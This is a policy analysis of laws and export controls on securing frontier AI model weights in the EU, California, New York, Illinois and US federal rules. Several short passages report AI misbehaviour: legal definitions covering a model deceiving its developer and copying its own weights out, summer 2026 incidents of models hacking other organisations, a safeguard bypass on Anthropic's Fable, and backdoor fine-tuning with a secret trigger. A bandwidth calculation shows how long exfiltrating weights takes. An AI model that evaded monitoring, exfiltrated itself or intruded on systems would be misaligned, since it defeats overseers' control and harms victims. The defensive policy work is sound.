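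But it is not obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Raising it to $10^{26}$ would relieve the smaller developers Sacks has in mind, but it would also put models like V4.1-Flash, which already fall below the threshold, even further from it. The Commission could raise the threshold and designate capable models that fall below it, though each designation requires evidence and staff, and the AI Office is short of staff.

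Changing the compute threshold would not fix a further problem with the Act's wording. A model has systemic risk if it matches "the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve. A developer whose model took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train in 2026 can reasonably argue that the model is far behind the leaders and should be released from the heavier duties. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network can still do so after a rival trains a better one. Lighter duties make sense if defences have improved in the meantime, but otherwise a fixed list of dangerous abilities, like the one in the 2023 American order, would be a better guide than a model's distance from the frontier.

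## California, New York and Illinois: duties to protect model weights from theft

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to secure a model's weights before training it. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed reasonable protections against thieves, including sophisticated government-run hacking groups. They would have had to report a theft or leak of weights within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe. A violation that caused harm or threatened public safety could have cost a developer 10% of what it spent on training compute, or 30% for a later violation.

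Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and imposes its main duties only on companies with high revenue, so the objection applies equally to it. SB 53 is much milder in other ways. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that that year's bills in California, New York and Michigan all departed from some of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, such as liability for developers.

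### Three laws with the same clause about weights

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and was the first US law on frontier AI. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes replaced most of the original bill with wording from California's law. Illinois followed in July with a law that copied much of the same wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

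The comparison below comes from the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with weight security and audits from 1 January 2028 |
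| Models covered | General models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Same | Same |
| Who must plan for weight security | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a framework that describes their approach | Publish and follow a framework that describes "in detail" how they handle it | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
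| Weight incidents to report | Unauthorised access, modification or copying that results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

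Illinois does not require large developers to secure their model weights until 1 January 2028. The duty appears only in the section on frameworks, which they need not have until then. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* wrongly gives the date as 1 January 2027. In 2027, large developers have to report incidents and file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses and main owners.

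The laws apply to few companies so far. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Each law also covers companies based outside the state if people in the state can use their models. New York exempts universities doing academic research.

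The revenue test leaves out some companies with very valuable weights. Suppose a laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors, trained a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations and sold $300 million worth of services last year. It has to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical incidents, but it doesn't need a plan for protecting its weights. In all three states, the civil penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers, so the laboratory would not be fined if it failed to report one.

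For a large developer, the framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. It makes sense to cover modification as well as theft, because an employee could fine-tune a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase, without taking any file out of the company. Researchers fine-tuned a model in this way in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

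"Unreleased" is less clear. The public can use a closed-weight model over the internet, but nobody outside the company has its weights, so the clause most naturally covers them until the developer publishes them. A half-trained model is a harder case. The laws define a weight as a parameter in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers save copies of a model during training. If a company plans a run of $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a copy saved at $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ may not count as a frontier model yet, although it would be valuable to a thief.

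### A theft that has not hurt anyone yet

None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the state when it discovers that a frontier model's weights have been stolen, because a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The injury may come months later and in another country, and the developer may never learn that the attackers used its model. Even if it does, its report would come too late to help the first victims.

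All three laws also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt, so the requirement would not help prevent the first injury, only later ones.

The laws also count it as a critical incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even if no one is injured, a developer probably has to report a model that tricks it and copies its own weights to an outside server, but it doesn't have to report a burglar who takes the same file.

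New York's legislature originally passed a broader reporting requirement. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists theft, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and "escape" of the weights as reportable incidents in that version, if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model that could help build a biological weapon would very likely have been reportable immediately. The amendments replaced the increased-risk condition with California's condition of death or injury.

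A narrow definition has some merit, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening the wrong folder, and a state office that receives hundreds of such reports may overlook a serious one. A legislature could avoid this by requiring reports only when someone has copied a substantial part of the weights out of the company. Embarrassment is also a weak reason not to report, because all three states already exempt incident reports from public-records requests. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill with a 72-hour deadline for reporting any unauthorised copying, shows that legislators can write the broader duty.

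California's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause property damage or loss. The definition determines which employees the law protects, including an engineer whose job is to prevent such thefts. The engineer may tell the attorney general if the company's conduct poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or if the company has broken the law. A harmless theft breaks no reporting rule, so the engineer would have to show that the theft was dangerous or that the company had not followed its own security framework.

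### Companies write their own standard

A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework, but none of the laws sets a minimum level of security that the developer must promise in it. If two developers have equally good protection, one that promised to withstand foreign intelligence services and fell short has broken the law, while one that promised only to withstand ordinary criminals and did so has not. Developers therefore have a legal reason to promise less.

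Publication is supposed to counteract this. Customers, journalists and rivals can compare the frameworks, and a company that weakens its own must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But outsiders may not learn much about weight security, because companies can redact whatever is necessary to protect their cybersecurity, which probably includes descriptions of how they secure their weights. New York's requirement to describe the measures "in detail" is subject to the same exception.

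From 2028, auditors in Illinois can check whether a developer has the security measures its framework describes. The auditor must be independent and competent, have no financial interest in the developer, and get access to unredacted documents. The developer must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor's job does not include judging whether the measures are adequate, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can pass.

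Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued for stronger duties on these grounds. The advocacy group preferred the original RAISE bill, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections and so gave the state recourse against a company that had none. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, instead calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

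Bailey's argument is good for tests of dangerous abilities, where last year's test may be useless on this year's model, but it is weaker for weight security. Banks, arms manufacturers and chip designers have been protecting valuable files from theft for decades, and restricting who can copy a file is sensible whatever the file can do. A regulator could therefore require some basic protections without predicting how AI will develop.

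New York has the best chance of doing something like this. Its law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. The office can issue regulations and add reporting requirements, so it could at least ask developers which attackers they have prepared for. It probably could not require a particular level of protection, because its power is to implement the law, which sets no such level.

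The fines are small compared with what a thief would gain. Heim and Koessler put the hardware for a run of $10^{26}$ operations at about $70 million, so California's maximum penalty for a violation is roughly 1.4% of that, and at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers have their own reasons to prevent theft, because a competitor with the weights could sell the same product without paying for the training. The main argument for a legal duty is that the harm a thief might do with the model would fall mostly on other people, so developers have less reason to pay to prevent it.

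### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used description of good weight security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model, in nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen password. Others include bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, and walking into a data centre. Many of these methods had already worked against other kinds of organisation.

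If a developer defends one route well, an attacker may use another, so RAND grouped defences by the type of attacker they should probably stop. The resources below are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Security level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks | $10,000 |
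| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations on a routine operation | A hundred specialists for a year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | A thousand specialists for years | $1 billion |

The hardware for a frontier training run costs $70 million, so a state that spends $10 million on stealing the model can expect to save money if its chance of success is better than one in seven. The $70 million excludes researchers' salaries and failed experiments, which the thief also avoids paying for. Protection at SL3 would therefore not cover some attackers who have both the means and a good reason to try.

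RAND advises developers aiming for the middle levels to keep the weights in a few closely monitored places, cut the number of people who can read them, and let everyone else use the model through a hardened interface that returns answers but never the weights. It also advises them to encrypt the weights even while processors are using them, and to pay outside experts to attempt a theft. No one could reach SL5 in 2024, and RAND expected that doing so would take years of work and help from governments.

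Strict security also slows research. Engineers who study a model's internals, including those who work on safety, need access to its weights, and every extra approval delays them. A law that required SL5 immediately would in effect forbid frontier training, while one that required SL2 would achieve little, because serious developers presumably meet it already. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to require SL3 or SL4, and how soon.

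The state laws offer a way to adopt such a scale without new legislation, because a company's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards. One candidate is the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers are meant to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

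In their 2025 documents, developers state their goals differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations are not claims that the company has reached those levels.

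In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced security measures against theft by most attackers, including organised criminals, but excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. This is roughly SL3 without its hardest part. A framework with this goal would be lawful under SB 53. SB 1047 had expressly mentioned the sophisticated attackers that Anthropic excluded.

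### Why a large file is easier to guard

Guarding model weights has one advantage over guarding most secrets. A password fits on a scrap of paper, while the weights of a frontier model take up so much space that a thief needs time to move them. The time is

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}{\text{bytes per second leaving the network}}$$

A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte per second, copying the file out takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. At 1 gigabyte per second, which a data centre's connection can easily handle, it takes 33 minutes. Theft is still possible under the cap, but the security team has about three weeks to notice a constant stream of data to an unauthorised destination. If the connection is cut halfway, the thief has a model with half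 its layers missing.

Quantisation reduces this advantage. At four bits per parameter, the file shrinks to half a terabyte, which an intruder could send out in under six days. The intruder can take a quantised version directly if the developer already stores one for its customers, and otherwise may be able to compress the weights on the company's own machines before sending them out. Smaller models are also quicker to steal. GPT-3's 350 gigabytes would take about four days, so models that do well with fewer parameters are harder to protect in this way.

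A cap on outgoing data must leave room for the model's answers, which is the harder problem. At about four bytes of text per token, a cap of 1 megabyte per second allows 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A service with a million people reading at once needs 200 megabytes per second, and at that rate 2 terabytes can leave in less than three hours. A single tight cap is therefore practical for a model that only employees use, but not for the whole of a popular chatbot.

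Developers can work around this by separating the machines. The servers that hold the weights pass short pieces of text to a second group of servers, which handles public requests and checks that the text looks like answers. Each connection between the two groups has its own low limit. The combined limit must also be low, because a thief who controls ten connections at 1 megabyte per second each needs only 2.3 days to copy the weights. Anthropic included limits on outgoing traffic among the more than 100 security controls it announced in 2025.

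Traffic limits do not stop someone from walking out with a 2-terabyte drive in a pocket, so they work only together with guards, locked racks and rules that prevent any employee from copying the weights alone. They also do not protect weights that the developer has legitimately sent to a cloud company with weaker security.

### Copying abilities without taking the file

An outsider can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, requires only an account and many questions, and the answers leave through the connection meant to carry them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its Claude models this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges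 through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the text would total about 64 gigabytes, roughly a thirtieth of the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

On 8 September, three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They have a point, because companies everywhere distil models, including their own, and no law forbids it as such. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service when the purpose is to build a competitor.

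Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. DeepSeek's technical reports support the second view to some extent, since they describe new architectures and a huge supply of automatically generated training tasks, neither of which a company can get by copying answers. However, a company accused of distillation would be unlikely to disclose it in such a report.

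Buying a teacher model's answers to train a student model does not fall under the state laws' duties on weights. The definition of a critical safety incident requires unauthorised access to the weights, their modification or their removal, and buying answers involves none of these. The student model may also fall outside these laws because, like the FRONTIER Act, they do not list the teacher's compute as part of the student's total.

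New York's original bill would have closed part of this second gap by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amendments removed this provision along with the rest of the old definition. The provision would have been hard to enforce against a company in Beijing, but it could have been useful against an American company that distilled a dangerous model into a smaller one below the threshold.

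Weight security is still worth having. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the developer has trained it to refuse to use, and can cheaply remove those refusals. A company that distils the model can copy only abilities that the model doesn't refuse to use, and has to pay for its own training run. Distillation is also slow and conspicuous enough that a developer can detect some of it and close the accounts involved. The duties in the three laws target theft, which is the worse problem, but a state that wanted to keep an ability from spreading would also have to address distillation.

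### The first year of SB 53

The public has very little evidence so far about how these laws are working. Only California's has been in force in 2026, and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, is due to publish its first summary from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. California's summary must be anonymous and combine the incidents. The law covers so few companies that describing an incident in any detail may identify the company involved, so the first summaries could contain little information.

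The summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, exposed a gap in the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI hack, and that Wiener, who wrote both California bills, considers this a mistake. This could happen because, under SB 53's definitions, an intrusion by a model that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its own developer in the way the law describes. New York's original bill also covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

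Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Such standards could set a minimum level of weight security, which SB 53 lacks. But SB 53 does not itself authorise any agency to set one, so a binding rule would need another legal basis or a new law.

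In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer and colleagues (2026) are more patient. They describe the law as a way of producing evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and the government checks them. They want California to build its capacity for independent evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This is a reasonable defence of letting companies write their own frameworks at first, but it depends on incident reports. If the state doesn't hear about a theft of weights until someone is injured, it cannot learn much about whether the companies' precautions are adequate.

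In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Colorado, Utah and Texas narrowed or withdrew legislation, while California, New York and Illinois kept theirs.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of a large developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check. A compute threshold lets a company predict this fairly well, while outsiders can easily check revenue, at least for companies that publish accounts. Neither measure indicates how much damage a thief could do with the weights. The legislature would have to vote on any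 change.

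## US export controls on model weights, January 2025 to November 2026

The state laws address theft of model weights, while export controls apply when a developer voluntarily transfers them to a customer or data centre abroad, or to a foreign employee in the United States.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues licences for items with both civilian and military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports don't need a licence. To find out whether it needs one, a company looks up its product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code, and then checks the destination, recipient and intended use. The bureau reviews some applications under a "presumption of approval" and others under a "presumption of denial", meaning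 it will probably refuse them.

The regulations cover information as well as goods. They define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A foreign engineer could read a blueprint in the United States and take the knowledge home, so the regulations count the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A chip designer in California who shows a controlled design to an Indian colleague on a work visa may need the same licence as for emailing it to India. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are permanent residents of the United States.

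### Entry 4E091

Until 2025, the US government applied export controls to AI almost entirely through chips. In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the control list as entry 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

The rule's introduction repeats the definition of a model weight from Biden's 2023 order, but the entry controls "parameters", meaning any value learned during training. The entry therefore avoided the gap in the 2023 wording, as the FRONTIER Act later did.

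The entry covered the parameters of closed-weight models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, counting fine-tuning but not data collection and preparation. The bureau chose this threshold partly because it expected models trained at that scale to make dangerous activities much easier. It also judged that controlling smaller models would achieve nothing, since companies already stored those models' weights all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

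The bureau chose to control weights because the other parts of a model are easier to get. Developers often publish their architectures, and a competent rival can reconstruct many of the unpublished ones, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. The bureau also feared that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group a model stripped of its safeguards.

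The bureau would have presumed denial of licences for most recipients. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 friendly places, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could have received weights without a licence. They could also have stored them outside those places, except in Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. In return, they would have had to take specified security measures. Federal law would have set a minimum level of security for some weights stored abroad, more than California, New York or Illinois requires for weights stored in the United States. A developer that never sent its weights abroad would have had no such duty.

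The rule also let American and allied companies give their foreign employees access to the weights, and let anyone abroad keep using a model over the internet. The government would restrict both in 2026. The bureau wanted the world to use American models while the weights stayed in safe places. The exemption for employees left a risk of espionage, because getting a spy hired is one of the methods on RAND's list. But requiring a licence for every foreign researcher would have seriously hindered laboratories that recruit worldwide.

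### Published weights and a moving threshold

Published weights needed no licence, however large the model. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and it judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. For example, small research groups could do safety research on open-weight models, and small firms had built good translation software on them.

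Under these rules, a developer needed a licence to send its weights to one bank in Brazil, and would probably not get it, but it could publish the same weights online without permission, where anyone could download them, including the Chinese military. The bureau was relying on companies' strong commercial reasons not to give away their best models.

The rule also exempted modest changes to published models. A company could train such a model further, using up to $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations or a quarter of a second figure, whichever was higher, and keep the result private without subjecting it to export controls. The dental start-up that might become a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act would have been far below this limit.

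The second figure was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. It was also meant to exempt closed models that had fallen behind, because nobody would steal a model when a better one was free to download. If matching the best published model took $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations, a closed model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ would need no licence, and the allowance for retraining a published model would rise to $10^{26}$.

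The exemption was meant to compare models' abilities, but its wording compared training operations. Suppose officials had chosen DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose pre-training took about $4.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, as the best open model. If that is roughly what a model of its ability needs, the exemption would free only closed models trained with fewer operations, which 4E091 did not cover anyway. An inefficiently trained closed model that used $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations and performed worse than V4.1-Flash would still need a licence. The bureau had assumed that closed developers trained more efficiently because of techniques they kept secret, so the comparison fails when the best open model was trained efficiently.

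### Weights trained abroad on American chips

The Diffusion Rule also covered models that had never been in the United States. US foreign direct product rules apply export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology, and the Diffusion Rule added such a rule for model weights. It treated a data centre as a plant, the controlled chips and servers inside as the plant's major components, and the weights as its product.

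For example, a French company that trained a closed model above the threshold on such chips in Lyon would have needed US permission to install a copy at a Brazilian bank. The bureau would have applied a presumption of denial because the bank's headquarters were outside the favoured group. Fine-tuning or quantising the model afterwards on uncontrolled machines would not have exempted it from this requirement.

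This would have been hard to enforce. Customs officers can inspect shipments of processors, but weights can be sent over the internet, so the bureau would have depended largely on what companies recorded and disclosed. A French company with American customers had reasons to comply, but a Chinese laboratory training on smuggled chips did not.

### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, mostly against its limits on how many chips each country could buy. No developer had to apply for a licence under 4E091.

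Entry 4E091 still stayed on the control list for 18 months after the announcement, until the bureau formally removed it on 19 November 2026. Some accounts treat the rule as gone from the day of the announcement or even earlier. In June 2026, the list still contained an entry for model weights that the government had promised not to enforce, and that month the government restricted two models by other means.

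### The letter of 12 June 2026

The bureau can require a licence for a particular export, even if no list entry covers it, by sending an "is informed" letter to a single company. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice, and the government had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

On 12 June 2026, ten days after an order by President Trump set up a voluntary framework for frontier models, Anthropic received an export-control letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. The letter went much further than the Diffusion Rule would have. Bloomberg published the text four days later. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the letter as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

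| | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any closed-weight model above $10^{26}$ operations, with exceptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only |
| Who counted as foreign | Depended mainly on where the recipient and its parent company were based | Everyone who was not an American citizen or permanent resident, and every company not incorporated in the United States |
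| Foreign employees of the developer | Exempt | Covered |
| Using the model over the internet | No new restriction | Covered, as Anthropic understood the order |

Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, within hours, while its other models stayed available. The company had no reliable way to sort users by nationality. Location data would not have helped, because the restriction covered foreign nationals in the United States but not Americans abroad. A company that sells weights to a few large buyers can check where each is headquartered, but a chatbot provider with hundreds of millions of users would have to inspect passports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed such checks.

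Anthropic and the administration gave very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

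Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow weakness that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick. The company said that no tester had found a universal method of defeating the safeguards, and that perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. It also said that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if it applied to everyone.

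Both accounts could be partly true, because a technique that finds trivial flaws in one demonstration may find serious ones elsewhere. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but the partner, if it was Amazon, had invested in Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate. The government gave the company only verbal evidence, and the letter did not describe the concern in detail, so outsiders had almost nothing to judge by. Rozenshtein adds that officials reportedly planned no similar order for other companies' models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the letter. This makes the letter hard to defend as the neutral application of a standard, though it doesn't show that the risk was invented.

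The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 the next day as part of an agreement.

### Is access to a model an export?

The letter's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's own staff. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. A German engineer who opens the weight file in San Francisco receives that technology, so requiring a licence makes legal sense, even if it excludes some of the people best able to repair the safeguards.

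Even in this case, the answer depends on how a court classifies weights. The regulations distinguish source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which computers run. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving object code is not. Computers also run weight files, and people cannot read them. A court that found weights more like object code than like a blueprint would conclude that the German engineer needs no licence. Entry 4E091 had settled the classification by listing weights as technology, but it exempted employees, so the government could not have used it to exclude them.

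Ordinary users receive only a model's answers, not its weights, and the bureau had long held that such arrangements are not exports. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, under the bureau's advisory opinions, a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The bureau reached a similar conclusion about renting out computing power in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014.

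Whether the letter applied to foreigners inside the United States depended on the meaning of "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Someone who chats with Fable sees even less of how it works than a factory visitor who glances at a machine.

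The government could reply that a model's answers can give the model away through distillation, which Anthropic itself had complained about in February. The Harvard essay counters that handing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. The comparison favours Anthropic even more than the essay suggests, because someone with the object code has the whole working program, while a Fable user has only some answers.

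The object-code rule helps Anthropic only with foreigners who are in the United States, because sending object code abroad has always been an export. For a user in Lisbon, Anthropic's better argument rests on the bureau's own opinions on hosted software. Distillation also seems a poor justification for so broad an order. The campaigns that Anthropic described involved millions of exchanges, so the risk might justify limits on volume or checks on suspicious accounts, but it hardly justifies stopping someone in Portugal from asking one question.

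Rozenshtein suggests treating the answers themselves as technology. If a model explains how to build a controlled cyber weapon, its answer may well be information necessary to develop a controlled item. The user certainly receives that answer, so this theory avoids the problem with "release". It would let the government require a developer to block certain kinds of answers to foreigners. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that the developer's filters do not work, so the legal case would depend on the factual dispute about Fable's safeguards. The Harvard essay notes that the letter was also badly written for this purpose, because it named the two models but not the dangerous answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

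The regulations the letter cited were another weakness. One concerns military-intelligence uses by recipients from a fixed set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter covered all foreigners, including Canadian students, and did not specify a military-intelligence use. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law gives the department a reason to control a new technology quickly, but it does not make using a model an export of it.

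Anthropic might also have argued that the models were exempt because the regulations do not cover widely disseminated software. The Harvard essay considers this plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's best argument, which is that using Fable over the internet does not transfer the model to anyone. If that is right, having hundreds of millions of users does not amount to disseminating the model.

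The Treasury's sanctions powers come closer to covering remote use in one respect, since its measures against Russia already extend to some cloud services. But those powers rest on a different statute, from which Congress has exempted "informational materials", and that exemption raises separate free-speech questions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House evidently doubted that existing export law covered such use. The vote doesn't prove what current law means, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, but the government would have less need for this one if remote access already counted as an export.

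Under the current rules, the government had a reasonable case for keeping foreign employees away from the weights but a weak one for cutting off users. The company Legion Legaltech argued against the user cutoff in a lawsuit filed against the government in Washington on 23 June, and also claimed that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Commerce lifted the restriction a week later. Federal courts generally decide only live disputes, so the government could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, and Legion could respond that officials might send another such letter at any time. The case may well end without a ruling on whether the government could cut off users.

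### From weights back to chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed 4E091 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, 91 FR 74970), a rule mainly about Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. In the rule's summary, the bureau explains the repeal only by saying that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule and was formalising the decision announced in May 2025. This administrative reason does not address whether the weights of advanced models are dangerous to export, which the bureau had discussed at length 22 months earlier.

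The bureau deleted other provisions on weights along with the list entry. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that welcomed the repeal, lists among them the claim of jurisdiction over weights trained abroad, the definition of "model weights" and a warning for cloud companies whose foreign customers were training large models. The bureau kept the worldwide reach of its separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

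The new rule restricts remote computing without declaring it an export. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The data centre also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer later. The licence condition attaches to the chips, which are physically exported. This is sounder law than the June letter, but it would not help the government control a model that runs on chips in the United States, because there is no export to attach a condition to.

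A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit numbers, the limit works out at

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16} = 750{,}000 \text{ trillion operations per second}$$

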